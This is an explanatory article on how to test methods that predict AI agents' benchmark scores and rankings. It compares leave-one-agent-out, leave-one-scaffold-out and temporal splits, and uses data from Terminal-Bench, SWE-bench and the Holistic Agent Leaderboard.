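# Leave-one-agent-out, leave-one-scaffold-out and temporal splits for predicting agent benchmark results

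## Agents, scaffolds and the table of results behind a leaderboard

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps. At each step it runs a command or opens a web page, reads the result and decides what to do next. Language models only produce text, so a program called the scaffold, or harness, carries out the model's commands and returns the results. An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a check for success, and its leaderboard ranks agents by the share of tasks they solve.

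Running a new agent on a whole benchmark can cost hundreds or sometimes thousands of dollars, so researchers try to predict its score or rank from cheaper data, usually its results on a few of the tasks and the full results of earlier agents. They test a prediction method by hiding the results of some earlier agents, predicting them from the rest, and comparing the predictions with the actual results. How hard the test is depends on which agents they hide. They can hide a single agent (leave-one-agent-out), every agent that shares a scaffold (leave-one-scaffold-out), or every agent submitted after a certain date (a temporal split). A method that does well on one of these tests may do badly on another.

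### Why one model gets several scores

Terminal-Bench tests how well agents work at the command line. Each task is a folder with an instruction, a sealed software environment and a test script, according to Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* overview. In SWE-bench, each task is a real issue from an open-source Python project, and the agent succeeds if its code change passes the project's hidden tests. In both benchmarks, the score depends only on whether the agent succeeds.

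How a model carries out an agent task depends heavily on the scaffold. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) describe a scaffold as the prompts, tools and control logic that a model needs for such tasks. In *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues give a longer list that includes memory, the trimming of long histories, calls to other models, voting among several attempts, self-critique and stopping rules. Any of these can determine whether the model succeeds. For example, a model that would have found a bug on its sixtieth step fails if the scaffold stops it at fifty.

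Each score belongs to one model running in one scaffold, and "agent" means that pair from here on. A model's reasoning-effort setting counts as part of the model, so o4-mini at low effort and o4-mini at high effort are two models.

CORE-Bench Hard shows how much the scaffold can matter. It has 45 tasks, each of which asks the agent to reproduce the results of a published scientific paper from its code. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public leaderboard run from Princeton University, OpenAI's model *GPT-4.1 (April 2025)* scores 33% in CORE-Agent, a scaffold written for this benchmark, and 22% in a general-purpose one. Four of Anthropic's Claude models have scores both in *CORE-Agent* and in *Claude Code*, Anthropic's own coding scaffold (the table leaves out runs at high reasoning effort):

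| Model | Score in CORE-Agent | Score in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 29% | 47% |

Opus 4.1 is the best of the four in one scaffold and the worst in the other. Each score comes from a single run, so Opus 4.1's fall of four tasks, at 2.2 points each, could be partly luck. Opus 4.5's gain of sixteen tasks is much harder to put down to luck. The leaderboard's team wrote in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, in December 2025, that they did not know the cause. They guessed that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work in Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which help weaker models, may hinder stronger ones.

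A model does not always score higher in its developer's own scaffold. Terminal-Bench reports that on the revised Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.5 scores 83.4% in OpenAI's Codex CLI and 78.2% in Terminus 2, the scaffold that the benchmark's team supplies, while Gemini 3 Pro scores 66.3% in Google's Gemini CLI and 74.4% in Terminus 2. If switching scaffolds changed every model's score by the same amount, a researcher could measure the change once and add it to each score. The model–scaffold interaction is the part of an agent's performance that its model and scaffold do not explain separately, and it is the main reason that results in an unfamiliar scaffold are hard to predict.

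### The result table

Behind a leaderboard's single column of scores lies a much larger table, with one row per agent and one column per task. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, writes it as a matrix X with n agents and m tasks. The entry Xᵢⱼ is 1 if agent i solved task j and 0 if it did not; where agents try each task several times, it is the fraction of successful tries. The agent's full score is the average of its row:

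yᵢ = (Xᵢ₁ + Xᵢ₂ + … + Xᵢₘ) / m

Splitting the rows by scaffold, model or date also requires those labels for each agent, and leaderboards do not always supply them cleanly. In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) assembled 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified, the 500-task version of SWE-bench. Of these, 34 had no disclosed model and 23 used several models. Bulut also had to merge different spellings of the same model and treat successive versions of a scaffold as one. Such decisions affect a leave-one-scaffold-out test, because if two versions of a scaffold have different labels, holding out one leaves a nearly identical scaffold in the training data.

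Two public sources supply most of the data for studies that compare these splits. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard covers nine benchmarks, from coding to customer service. Kapoor and colleagues ran one or two scaffolds per benchmark for the original paper, and the site has since added more, so benchmarks now usually have two or three. Agents are rarely run more than once on the same benchmark. On the leaderboard's page for *CORE-Bench Hard*, 47 of the 49 agents have a single run, so nearly every entry in that table is 0 or 1, which makes it hard to tell a lucky success from a reliable one.

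Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, and each agent attempts every task five times. When Ndzomga collected the data, its leaderboard held 101 agents in 23 scaffolds. It also has a usable history, since 50 of those agents were there at launch in October 2025 and 51 arrived over the next three and a half months. Ndzomga's eight benchmarks, seven of them from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, look like this:

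| Benchmark | Kind of task | Tasks | Agents | Scaffolds | Median cost of a run | Most expensive run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | fixing software issues | 50 | 28 | 2 | $163 | $1,600 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | reproducing papers | 45 | 38 | 2 | $66 | $510 |
| GAIA | answering questions with web search | 165 | 32 | 2 | $140 | $2,829 |
| Online Mind2Web | using websites | 300 | 22 | 2 | $276 | $1,610 |
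| SciCode | scientific programming | 65 | 24 | 2 | $67 | $625 |
| TAU-bench Airline | airline customer service | 50 | 26 | 2 | $22 | $180 |
| USACO | competitive programming | 307 | 13 | 2 | $56 | $276 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | command-line work | 89 | 101 | 23 | not published | not published |

The first version of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost about $40,000 for 21,730 attempts at tasks. Kapoor and colleagues skipped Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000. The number of tasks doesn't reliably predict the cost of a run. The median run on the 50-task SWE-bench set costs $163, but the cost per task ranges from $0.08 to $32, depending on the model and the scaffold. In *Agent Psychometrics* (2026), Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues put an average run on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified at $350 to $500, only two to three times the cost of the 50-task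 run. In *Evaluating More with Less* (2026), a run of the inexpensive model DeepSeek V3.2 on 296 tasks of a multilingual version of SWE-bench cost $114.

Both sources have changed since these studies used them. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* site has stopped adding new models while its team works on measuring reliability. The Terminal-Bench team released version 2.1 in May 2026 after repairing 28 of the 89 tasks. Some had instructions that did not match their tests, and others relied on outside resources that had changed. Most of the agents the team re-ran scored higher on the repaired version, one by 12.1%. The agents themselves had not changed, so results from the two versions do not belong in the same table.

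### Training agents, held-out agents and nested cross-validation

To test a prediction method, the researcher first divides the agents into two groups. Only the training agents' results may be used to choose tasks and fit a predictor. The held-out agents stand in for new agents. In most studies, the researcher looks up a held-out agent's results on the chosen tasks only, predicts its full score or rank, and then checks the prediction against the agent's complete row in the table of results. One such round is called a fold. Cross-validation repeats the round with different agents held out until there are enough predictions to judge the method.

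Researchers have to choose tasks inside each fold, after removing the held-out agent's row. This is easy to get wrong because choosing tasks feels like preparation rather than part of the prediction. Suppose there are ten agents, and the rule is to keep the tasks that 30 to 70 percent of agents solve (Ndzomga's mid-range filter). Three agents solved a certain task, including the one to be predicted. With all ten agents counted, the pass rate is 30 percent and the task stays, but without the held-out agent it is two in nine, or 22 percent, and the task is dropped. A researcher who filters before holding out the agent therefore keeps the task only because that agent solved it, which nobody would know about a new agent.

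The leak gets worse with methods that search for the subset of tasks whose results best match the full scores. If the search includes the held-out agent, it will favor tasks that happen to predict that agent's score well, and the measured error will be smaller than it would be for a new agent. Nested cross-validation prevents this by selecting the tasks again in every fold, using only the training agents' results.

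The chosen tasks can therefore differ from fold to fold, so the test measures a procedure for choosing tasks rather than any particular list of them. For each agent, *cua-speedrun* (2026), a speed benchmark for agents that operate computers, built a task subset from the other agents' results and compared the agent's score on the subset with its full score. After settling on a subset size, it built the final subset from all the agents' results. That final subset was not tested on a held-out agent, and the evidence for it is that the same procedure worked when each agent was left out in turn.

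Nesting keeps the held-out agent's own results from leaking in, but it does not make the held-out agents resemble future ones. A systematic difference between the training agents and the agents to be predicted is called a distribution shift. New agents may have stronger models that solve tasks no earlier agent could, or a scaffold with a new tool that makes one kind of task easy without affecting the others. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, agents added after launch used 17 types of scaffold that were absent from the original batch. Hiding one random agent from a set of similar agents gives little idea of how well a method handles such a shift, so researchers also hold out agents in groups.

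### Holding out tasks is a different test

All of these splits remove rows from the result table. Researchers can also remove columns, and the two are easy to confuse because both are called held-out data. In one study, Ge and colleagues hold out tasks, to test whether a task's text and code can predict its difficulty, then scattered single results, then agents, and finally a whole benchmark. Only the test with held-out agents concerns predicting a new agent's score on a benchmark that other agents have already taken.

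Holding out tasks tests whether a ranking of agents carries over to other work. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui et al., 2026) proposes such tests for industrial maintenance agents, such as checking whether their ranking on tasks about chillers holds for hydraulic pumps. It cites a 149-team competition with a public and a hidden evaluation. On the planning track, the rank correlation between the two evaluations (1 means the same order, 0 no relation) was 0.69 across 20 teams. On the execution track it was −0.13 across 13 teams, too few to distinguish it from zero. Neither correlation measures how well a tenth of the public tasks would have predicted the public ranking. That prediction might be excellent even if the public ranking is a poor guide to the ranking on the next set of tasks.

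### Six agents as a worked example

The differences between the splits are easiest to see in a made-up table small enough to check by hand. There are three models, A, B and C, and three scaffolds, X, Y and Z. Only six of the nine possible agents exist, each with the month in which its developers submitted it:

| | Scaffold X | Scaffold Y | Scaffold Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | AX (April) | AY (February) | – |
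| Model B | BX (January) | BY (March) | – |
| Model C | CX (May) | – | CZ (June) |

The gaps are realistic. In Bulut's SWE-bench data, 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold. Now take AX as the agent to predict:

| Split | Training agents | What they still reveal about AX |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-agent-out | BX, CX, AY, BY, CZ | its model (through AY) and its scaffold (through BX and CX) |
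| Leave-one-agent-out, within scaffold X | BX, CX | its scaffold |
| Leave-one-scaffold-out | AY, BY, CZ | its model |
| Leave-one-model-out | BX, CX, BY, CZ | its scaffold |
| Model and scaffold both removed | BY, CZ | neither |
| Temporal window | BX, AY, BY | its model and its scaffold |

Leave-one-agent-out removes only AX, so model A and scaffold X both still appear in the training data. Ge and colleagues require this in their test with held-out agents, where they drop any agent whose model or scaffold is missing from the training data. Leave-one-scaffold-out removes AX, BX and CX, and the three remaining agents are used to predict all three. Leave-one-model-out removes AX and AY. Removing every agent that contains A or X leaves only two agents to learn from in a table this small. These larger removals make the test harder because the remaining agents are less like AX and because there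 are fewer of them.

CZ is the only agent in scaffold Z, so holding out the agent also holds out the scaffold, and leave-one-agent-out then requires a prediction for a scaffold that no training agent uses. In Bulut's data, 34 of the 65 scaffolds have just one run. On a leaderboard like that, many leave-one-agent-out splits are also leave-one-scaffold-out splits.

The temporal window predicts each agent from earlier ones. It needs a few agents to start from, such as the three from January to March. In April it predicts AX from BX, AY and BY, then adds AX to the training agents. In May it predicts CX from those four, and model C is new. In June it predicts CZ from all five. The training agents now include CX, which uses model C, but scaffold Z is new.

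## What is predicted, and how much of the new agent is already known

A split determines which agents' results researchers may learn from. The difficulty of the test also depends on whether they predict a score or only a rank, and on how much they already know about the new agent.

### Scores and ranks

Score prediction means estimating an agent's full score. Researchers judge it by the average error in percentage points or by R², which compares the squared errors with those of a simple guess that gives every agent the average score:

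R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is agent i's actual full score, ŷᵢ is its predicted score, and ȳ is the average of the actual scores. Perfect predictions give an R² of 1. Predictions as accurate as guessing ȳ for every agent give 0, and less accurate ones give a negative number.

Rank prediction means estimating only the order of the agents. Spearman's ρ is the correlation between their predicted and actual ranks. Kendall's τ compares agents two at a time. If C pairs are in the right order, D pairs are in the wrong order and there are no ties, then

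τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Both measures run from −1, when the predicted order is exactly backwards, to 1, when it is exactly right.

A prediction can get every score wrong and still get the order right, as with these five made-up agents:

| Agent | Actual score | Predicted score | Error in points | Actual rank | Predicted rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 70% | 75% | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Q | 60% | 70% | 10 | 2 | 2 |
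| S | 50% | 65% | 15 | 3 | 3 |
| T | 40% | 60% | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| U | 30% | 55% | 25 | 5 | 5 |

The squared errors add up to 1,375. Guessing 50% for every agent would give 1,000, so R² is 1 − 1.375, or about −0.38. Yet ρ and τ are both 1. Each predicted score is 40 points plus half the actual score, so doubling the prediction and subtracting 80 gives the actual score. Researchers can learn a correction like this from training agents, but it helps only if the same rule holds for new agents.

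If a second prediction swaps Q and S, nine of the ten pairs are still in the right order, so τ is (9 − 1)/10, or 0.80, and ρ is 0.90. Without ties, the share of correctly ordered pairs is always (τ + 1)/2, so a τ of 0 means 50 percent, no better than tossing a coin for each pair. Because ρ depends on squared differences in rank, it falls further than τ when one agent is ranked far from its true position. If P dropped from first to last and the others kept their order, τ would be 0.20 and ρ would be 0.

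Ndzomga uses τ_b, a version of τ that adjusts for ties, and converts it to a share of correct pairs in the same way. The conversion is exact only when no agents tie. A prediction that gives Q and S the same score and orders every other pair correctly has a τ_b of 0.95. This converts to 97 percent of pairs, although the prediction ordered only 90 percent correctly. Ties are hard to avoid with few tasks. Fifteen tasks with one attempt each allow only 16 different averages, and Ndzomga's data for CORE-Bench Hard contains 38 agents.

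Another weakness of τ is that a swap between two agents half a point apart counts as much as one between agents thirty points apart. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, predicted missing scores in a table of 84 language models and 133 benchmarks. They ordered 83.8 percent of all pairs correctly, and 92.1 percent of pairs whose scores differed by at least five points, so many of the mistakes were between models less than five points apart.

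R² has a different problem, which matters when comparing splits, because it depends on how spread out the held-out agents' scores are. A typical error of 5 points would give an R² of 0.88 for the five agents above, whose scores have a standard deviation of about 14 points. The same error would give an R² of 0 for a group with a standard deviation of 5 points. A scaffold whose agents score about the same can therefore have a low R² even if the predictions are only a few points off.

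R² also depends on which average it is measured against. In Ndzomga's formula, ȳ is the average score of the agents whose errors are summed. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026), a paper on choosing which benchmarks to run, uses the average of the training models instead. Suppose the training average is 50%, three strong new agents score 70%, 75% and 80%, and each prediction is 5 points too low. R² is −0.5 against the new agents' own average and 0.96 against the training average. An R² for later, stronger agents therefore means little unless the study states which average it used.

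The right target to predict depends on the use. Ndzomga argues that predicting the order of agents is enough because people mostly use leaderboards to compare them, but advises against relying on a task subset for claims about absolute capability. A company deciding whether an agent fixes enough bugs to be worth its price needs the score, because even the best agent on the leaderboard may not be good enough.

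### Three kinds of evidence about the new agent

The usual approach is to run the new agent on a subset of tasks and estimate its results on the rest. Another, used in *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026), is to start the agent on every task and stop each run once the early steps make the outcome fairly clear. A third is to predict the agent's results from the names of its model and scaffold, without running it.

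The same split is a harder test when researchers know less about the new agent. In the six-agent example, holding out scaffold X means predicting results for agent AX when no training agent uses X. If researchers run AX on a few tasks, they can still see how well model A works in scaffold X. If they see only its early steps, they have to interpret its behavior using runs from other scaffolds. If they have only the names, they know nothing about X and can do little better than assume it is an average scaffold. A good leave-one-scaffold-out result for a method that uses a task subset is therefore no evidence that a names-only method would work.

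Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept the split fixed and varied how many of the new model's scores they already knew. They predicted benchmark scores for 27 models, using only other models released before each one. The median error was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

Part of this improvement is automatic, because they counted each known score as a prediction with zero error. If a model has 25 scores and ten are known, its median error is the thirteenth smallest of the 25. Ten of those errors are zero, so the median is only the third smallest of the errors on the fifteen predicted scores. The typical error on the scores they had to predict was therefore larger than 2.57 points.

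In *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026), Helm, Ghosh and colleagues formally distinguish between a new model that has answered some of a benchmark's questions and one that has answered none. They tested both cases on 18 language-model benchmarks, with scores from 0 to 1. The average error of their combined method was 0.073 when the model had answered eight questions on each benchmark, and 0.100 when it had answered none on the benchmark being predicted.

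With one answer per benchmark, however, the error was 0.126, higher than with none. This is probably because in the test with no answers, the model had still answered half the questions on about half of the benchmarks. Results on other benchmarks can help prediction more than a single result on the benchmark itself. When an agent has no results on a benchmark, what is known about it can therefore range from only its name to a long record on other benchmarks, and a study's accuracy depends on how much is known.

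### Choosing the tasks

Ndzomga recommends choosing the task subset with the mid-range filter, which keeps the tasks that 30 to 70 percent of training agents solve. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, it keeps 39 of the 89 tasks. The idea is that a task cannot help rank agents if all of them or none of them solve it. Ten agents form 45 pairs. A task that five of them solve separates 25 pairs, since each of the five that solve it ranks above each of the five that fail. A task that three solve separates 21 pairs, and a task that one solves separates nine.

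If p is the share of agents that solve a task, the number of agent pairs the task separates is proportional to p(1−p). This product is largest when p is 50 percent, where it equals 0.25. It is still 0.21 at 30 and 70 percent, and it falls to half its maximum at about 15 and 85 percent.

Item response theory, the statistical theory behind exams such as the SAT, leads to the same formula. It gives each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty. In its simplest form, p(1−p) is the Fisher information of a question, which measures how much one answer narrows down the test-taker's ability. In the theory, p is one agent's chance of solving the task, while the filter uses the share of all training agents that solved it. These are about the same for an agent of average ability. They differ for a much stronger agent, which may solve nearly everything in the middle range, so the hard tasks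 that the filter dropped would reveal more about its ability.

The filter also does not account for which agents solve a task. Half of them might solve it because their scaffolds happen to include the right tool, not because they are better overall. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) address this in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* by choosing questions whose results are closely related to the full score but not to the results on questions already chosen. On language-model benchmarks, this rule mostly selected questions of medium difficulty, which supports the idea behind the filter. With results from only a few training models, however, a subset that covered the whole range of difficulty gave smaller errors.

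Some benchmarks have too few tasks in the 30 to 70 percent range. SciCode has only four out of 65, so Ndzomga leaves it out of the main results for the filter. If less than a tenth of a benchmark's tasks are in the range, Ndzomga suggests widening it to 25 to 75 percent, and then to 15 to 85 percent.

Ndzomga compares the filter with five other rules. A larger subset would have an unfair advantage, so in each fold every rule gets as many tasks as the filter kept:

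| Rule | How it chooses k tasks |
|---|---|
| Mid-range | keeps every task that 30 to 70 percent of training agents solve, which sets k |
| Greedy | adds one task at a time, always the one that most improves R² among the training agents |
| Random | draws k tasks at random, with 100 separate draws |
| Stratified | draws evenly from ten levels of difficulty |
| Easiest | takes the k tasks that the most training agents solve |
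| Hardest | takes the k tasks that the fewest training agents solve |

The greedy rule relies most on the training data. At each step it tries every remaining task, predicts each training agent's full score from the other training agents, and keeps the task that improves the predictions most. With a few dozen agents and hundreds of tasks, some tasks will seem to improve them by chance. Random selection needs no earlier results, so comparing the other rules with it shows whether the choice of tasks matters. Ndzomga found that the mid-range filter gave the best rankings on average and that selecting the hardest tasks gave by far the worst.

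### From results on a subset to a rank or a score

Ndzomga predicts ranks by ordering agents by their average result on the chosen tasks. This average is not a good estimate of the full score, because the chosen tasks are not typical of the benchmark. For example, a benchmark might have 100 tasks, including ten that every agent solves, 50 that none can, and 40 in the middle range that make up the subset. An agent that solves 24 of the middle tasks averages 60% on the subset, but its full score is 34%. An agent that solves 12 averages 30% and has a full score of 22%. The averages put the two agents in the right order, but both are higher than the full scores.

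In this example, every training agent's full score is 10 points plus 0.4 times its subset average, and researchers could learn that formula from those agents. The formula would fail for the first new agent to solve any of the 50 hard tasks. If that agent solved 24 middle tasks and ten hard ones, the formula would still give 34%, but its actual score would be 44%.

For score prediction, Ndzomga learns a more flexible formula by ridge regression. It gives each chosen task its own weight and adds up the weighted results. As Bowyer and colleagues write the method, the constant w₀ and the weights wⱼ are the ones that minimize

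Σᵢ (yᵢ − w₀ − Σⱼ wⱼXᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ wⱼ²

The first part is the total squared error on the training agents. The second penalizes large weights, with strength λ. Ndzomga uses λ = 1 throughout, while Bowyer and colleagues choose λ by cross-validation.

The penalty matters because there are often more tasks than agents. On Online Mind2Web, the filter keeps about 95 tasks for only 22 agents. Without a penalty, many sets of weights could fit the training agents perfectly, and most would predict poorly for a new agent. The penalty favors small weights, so no single task can have much influence unless the data strongly support it.

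Small weights also pull predictions toward the middle. When Bowyer and colleagues plotted predicted scores against actual ones, their method tended to overestimate the weakest models and underestimate the strongest. They advise against using such subsets to predict a model much better or worse than the training models, because the new model may pass or fail every question in the subset.

A random subset avoids this bias because every task is equally likely to be drawn. Over many draws, its average score is neither too high nor too low, however strong the new agent is, but a single draw can be well off. For an agent that solves half of 89 tasks, with one attempt at each, the average over 39 random tasks typically misses the full score by about six points.

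### Predicting from names alone

With no results from the new agent, a prediction has to come from other agents that share its model or its scaffold. Ge and colleagues extend item response theory to do this. They split an agent's ability into two parts:

log-odds of success = model ability + scaffold ability − task difficulty

The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance, 1 means 73% and −1 means 27%. Suppose a model has an ability of 1, a scaffold has an ability of 0.5 and a task has a difficulty of 0.5. The log-odds of success are 1 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, so the agent has a 73% chance. With a scaffold of ability −0.5, the chance falls to 50%. If the task's difficulty were 2.5, the same change of scaffold would lower the chance from 27% to 12%. A given change of scaffold always shifts the log-odds by the same amount, but its effect in percentage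 points depends on the task.

In the six-agent example, this is enough to predict AX without running it. Suppose the log-odds of solving a certain task are 0.5 for BX and −0.5 for BY. With model B, the log-odds are then 1 higher with scaffold X than with scaffold Y. If AY has log-odds of 0, AX should have log-odds of 1, or a 73% chance of solving the task. Averaging AX's chances over all tasks gives its predicted score on the full benchmark. To predict only the order of agents, we only need to add each agent's model and scaffold abilities.

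The calculation needs results from other agents that use A and from others that use X. If every agent that uses scaffold X is held out, the training data can't be used to estimate how good X is. The same problem arises for a new model if all of its agents are held out, so Ge and colleagues exclude such agents from their test. The formula also assumes that a better scaffold helps every model equally in log-odds. The reversal between Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench Hard casts doubt on that assumption.

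Ge and colleagues also compared how well the names and actual results predict an agent's ability. They held out 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified and estimated each one's ability from its model and scaffold. The average error was 0.79 in log-odds, enough to turn a 50% chance into 69%. When they started with almost no assumptions and ran tasks at random, they needed about ten tasks to match that accuracy. They then started from the name-based estimate and updated it after each task, choosing the next task with the largest p(1−p), where p is the agent's estimated chance of success. This helped most in the first few tasks. By about 40 tasks, all the methods they compared were about equally accurate.

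### Why a subset always predicts part of the full score

Unlike the other kinds of evidence, a task subset has the advantage that its tasks count toward the full score, so some of the correlation between the subset score and the full score is automatic.

To see how much, suppose that the tasks have nothing in common, so that doing well on one says nothing about doing well on another. Suppose also that results vary equally on every task, with variance v. The total over k chosen tasks has variance kv, and the total over all m tasks has variance mv. The two totals share only the k chosen tasks, so their covariance is kv. The correlation is

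kv / (√(kv) × √(mv)) = √(k/m)

For 39 of 89 tasks, this is 0.66, a figure calculated from the size of the subset rather than taken from Ndzomga's paper. If the totals roughly follow a bell curve, it corresponds to a τ of about 0.46, with 73 percent of pairs in the right order. The ranking agrees this well even though no agent in this imaginary benchmark is really better than another and results on the chosen tasks cannot be used to predict results on the other 50.

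The effect is well known in psychological testing. *Part-Whole Correlations and Test Reliability* (Tucker, 1951) gives a table of the correlations to expect between part of a test and the whole. *Subscale/total correlations* (Evans, 2021) gives the formula above and checks it by simulating 5,000 people who answer 12 unrelated questions at random. Evans divided the questions into three groups of four. Scores on the three groups were almost uncorrelated with one another, but their correlations with the total were 0.57, 0.58 and 0.59, close to the expected √(4/12), or 0.577.

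Real agent tasks do have something in common, so the overlap explains only part of the correlation. Ndzomga reports the average correlation between pairs of tasks on each benchmark. Call it r, and assume for simplicity that every pair has the same correlation. The expected correlation between the subset and the full score is then

√[k(1 + (m−1)r) / (m(1 + (k−1)r))]

The table compares this with the correlation between the subset and the remaining tasks, where there is no overlap. The first three columns of numbers are Ndzomga's, and the last three are new calculations from them:

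| Benchmark | Tasks in subset (k) | All tasks (m) | Average correlation between tasks (r) | Correlation from overlap alone | Expected with full score | Expected with remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 39 | 89 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Online Mind2Web | 95 | 300 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 15 | 45 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| TAU-bench Airline | 28 | 50 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.68 |

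These estimates are rough because real tasks differ in how much they vary and how closely they are related. They suggest that overlap makes little difference on Terminal-Bench, where agents that do well on some tasks tend to do well on others. It matters much more on TAU-bench Airline, where the subset contains over half the tasks and the tasks are only weakly related.

Overlap can also favor one selection rule over another, even when both choose the same number of tasks. Results vary most on tasks that about half the agents solve, so those tasks account for more of the differences in full scores. If a benchmark has 100 unrelated tasks, 40 that are each solved by half the agents and 60 that are each solved by a tenth, the score on the 40 middle tasks has a correlation of 0.81 with the full score, compared with 0.48 for the score on 40 of the hard tasks. Part of the mid-range filter's advantage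 over choosing the hardest tasks could therefore come from overlap.

This is fine if the aim is only to estimate the published score, because the new agent has already completed those tasks. It is a problem when someone takes a high correlation as evidence that a few tasks can stand in for the rest. Correlating the subset with only the remaining tasks removes the effect. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* does this with whole benchmarks, measuring errors only on those it did not select. For Terminal-Bench, the public result table has the data needed to compare each agent's average on the 39 chosen tasks with its average on the other 50.

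## Holding out one agent at a time

Leave-one-agent-out keeps more data for training than any other split. For each agent in the result table, the researcher

1. removes the agent's row,
2. chooses a task subset using only the remaining rows,
3. fits the predictor to the remaining rows,
4. looks up the removed agent's results on the chosen tasks and predicts its full score from them, and
5. records the prediction and puts the row back.

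With n agents, this gives n predictions, each from a predictor trained on the other n − 1 agents. Ndzomga did this for all 101 agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0, training each predictor on the other 100. The result estimates how well the method would predict the performance of one more agent of the kinds already on the leaderboard.

The within-scaffold version follows the same steps, but starts from a table of only the agents in one scaffold. It estimates how well the method would predict a new model in a familiar scaffold, using results from that scaffold alone. Ndzomga ran this version only for scaffolds with at least ten agents. On Terminal-Bench, these were Terminus 2 (30 agents), Mini-SWE-Agent (13) and OpenHands (12).

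### Less variety, but less to learn from

Ndzomga's results were worse on average within scaffolds than across all agents, even though the within-scaffold test looks easier because every training agent shares the held-out agent's scaffold. This is probably because each predictor had far fewer agents to learn from, for example 11 instead of 100 for OpenHands.

A small training group makes it harder to tell which tasks are of medium difficulty. Suppose every agent has an even chance of solving a task, and each tries it once. The mid-range filter wrongly drops the task if the share of training agents that solve it falls outside the 30 to 70 percent range. This happens about 2 percent of the time with 37 training agents and 23 percent of the time with 11.

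Fitting the predictor also gets harder. Tipton (2026), in *Designing for Prediction*, works out how much this costs in ordinary least squares, which is ridge regression without the penalty. If there are n agents and p chosen tasks, and no agent's results are very unusual, estimating the weights increases the expected squared error by a fraction

(p + 1) / (n − p − 1)

With five tasks, the expected squared error increases by about 6 percent for 101 agents and doubles for 12 agents. The increase is larger if a few agents are unusual. Ridge regression's penalty reduces this increase.

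Comparing the two versions therefore mixes the effect of sharing a scaffold with the effect of having less data. To separate them, a researcher could predict each OpenHands agent twice, once from the other 11 OpenHands agents and once from 11 agents drawn at random from the whole leaderboard.

### Most new agents have familiar parts

When a researcher holds out a single agent, other agents that share its model or scaffold usually stay in the training data. Some are near-copies that differ only in reasoning effort. On USACO, o4-mini scored 64.8% at high effort and 53.1% at low effort in the same scaffold. Holding out one of these two agents leaves the other in a training set of only a dozen.

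Near-copies probably make the test easier, because agents with the same model and scaffold are likely to have similar strengths and weaknesses. The test is still not trivial, since the two o4-mini runs differ by nearly 12 points. A researcher could measure how much near-copies help by holding out all of a model's effort settings together. Ndzomga does not report such a test.

### Predicting agents from names alone

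Bulut measured how much these familiar parts help, using a method whose only inputs are the names of an agent's model and scaffold. Like the method of Ge and colleagues, it adds a model ability to a scaffold ability. If a model or scaffold is missing from the training data, the method uses the average ability for it.

Bulut tested the method on 143 Terminal-Bench 2.0 runs by leaving out one run at a time. For the 166 runs of SWE-bench Verified, Bulut instead divided the runs at random into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. There were three simpler rules for comparison:

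- **Overall average:** predict the average score of all training runs.
- **Same-model average:** predict the average score of the training runs that use the same model.
- **Additive rule:** add the same-model average to the same-scaffold average, then subtract the overall average.

The table gives average errors in percentage points. The last column shows how often the method's 95% interval for an agent's ability contained the ability estimated from its full results. A dash means Bulut gives no figure.

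| Benchmark | In the training data | Held-out runs | Bulut's method | Same-model average | Additive rule | Overall average | Interval coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | model and scaffold | 102 | 4.1 | 4.9 | 12.1 | 18.4 | 93% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | only one of them | 31 | 10.9 | – | – | – | 90% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | neither | 8 | 19.6 | – | – | – | – |
| SWE-bench Verified | the same pair | 24 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 10.3 | 14.4 | 58% |
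| SWE-bench Verified | model and scaffold, but never together | 36 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 13.7 | 19.3 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified | only one of them | 83 | 11.2 | 15.7 | 9.6 | 16.1 | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified | neither | 23 | 11.7 | 11.8 | 11.8 | 11.8 | 100% |

On Terminal-Bench, 102 of the 141 runs in the table have a model and a scaffold that both appear elsewhere in the data. A held-out agent is therefore usually a new combination of known parts, and its score is fairly easy to predict. Errors are much larger for agents with an unfamiliar model or scaffold, but an average over all the held-out runs would hide this. On SWE-bench Verified, 106 of the 166 held-out runs had an unfamiliar model, scaffold or both. The same method can do well on one leaderboard and badly on another because their agents share models and scaffolds to different degrees.

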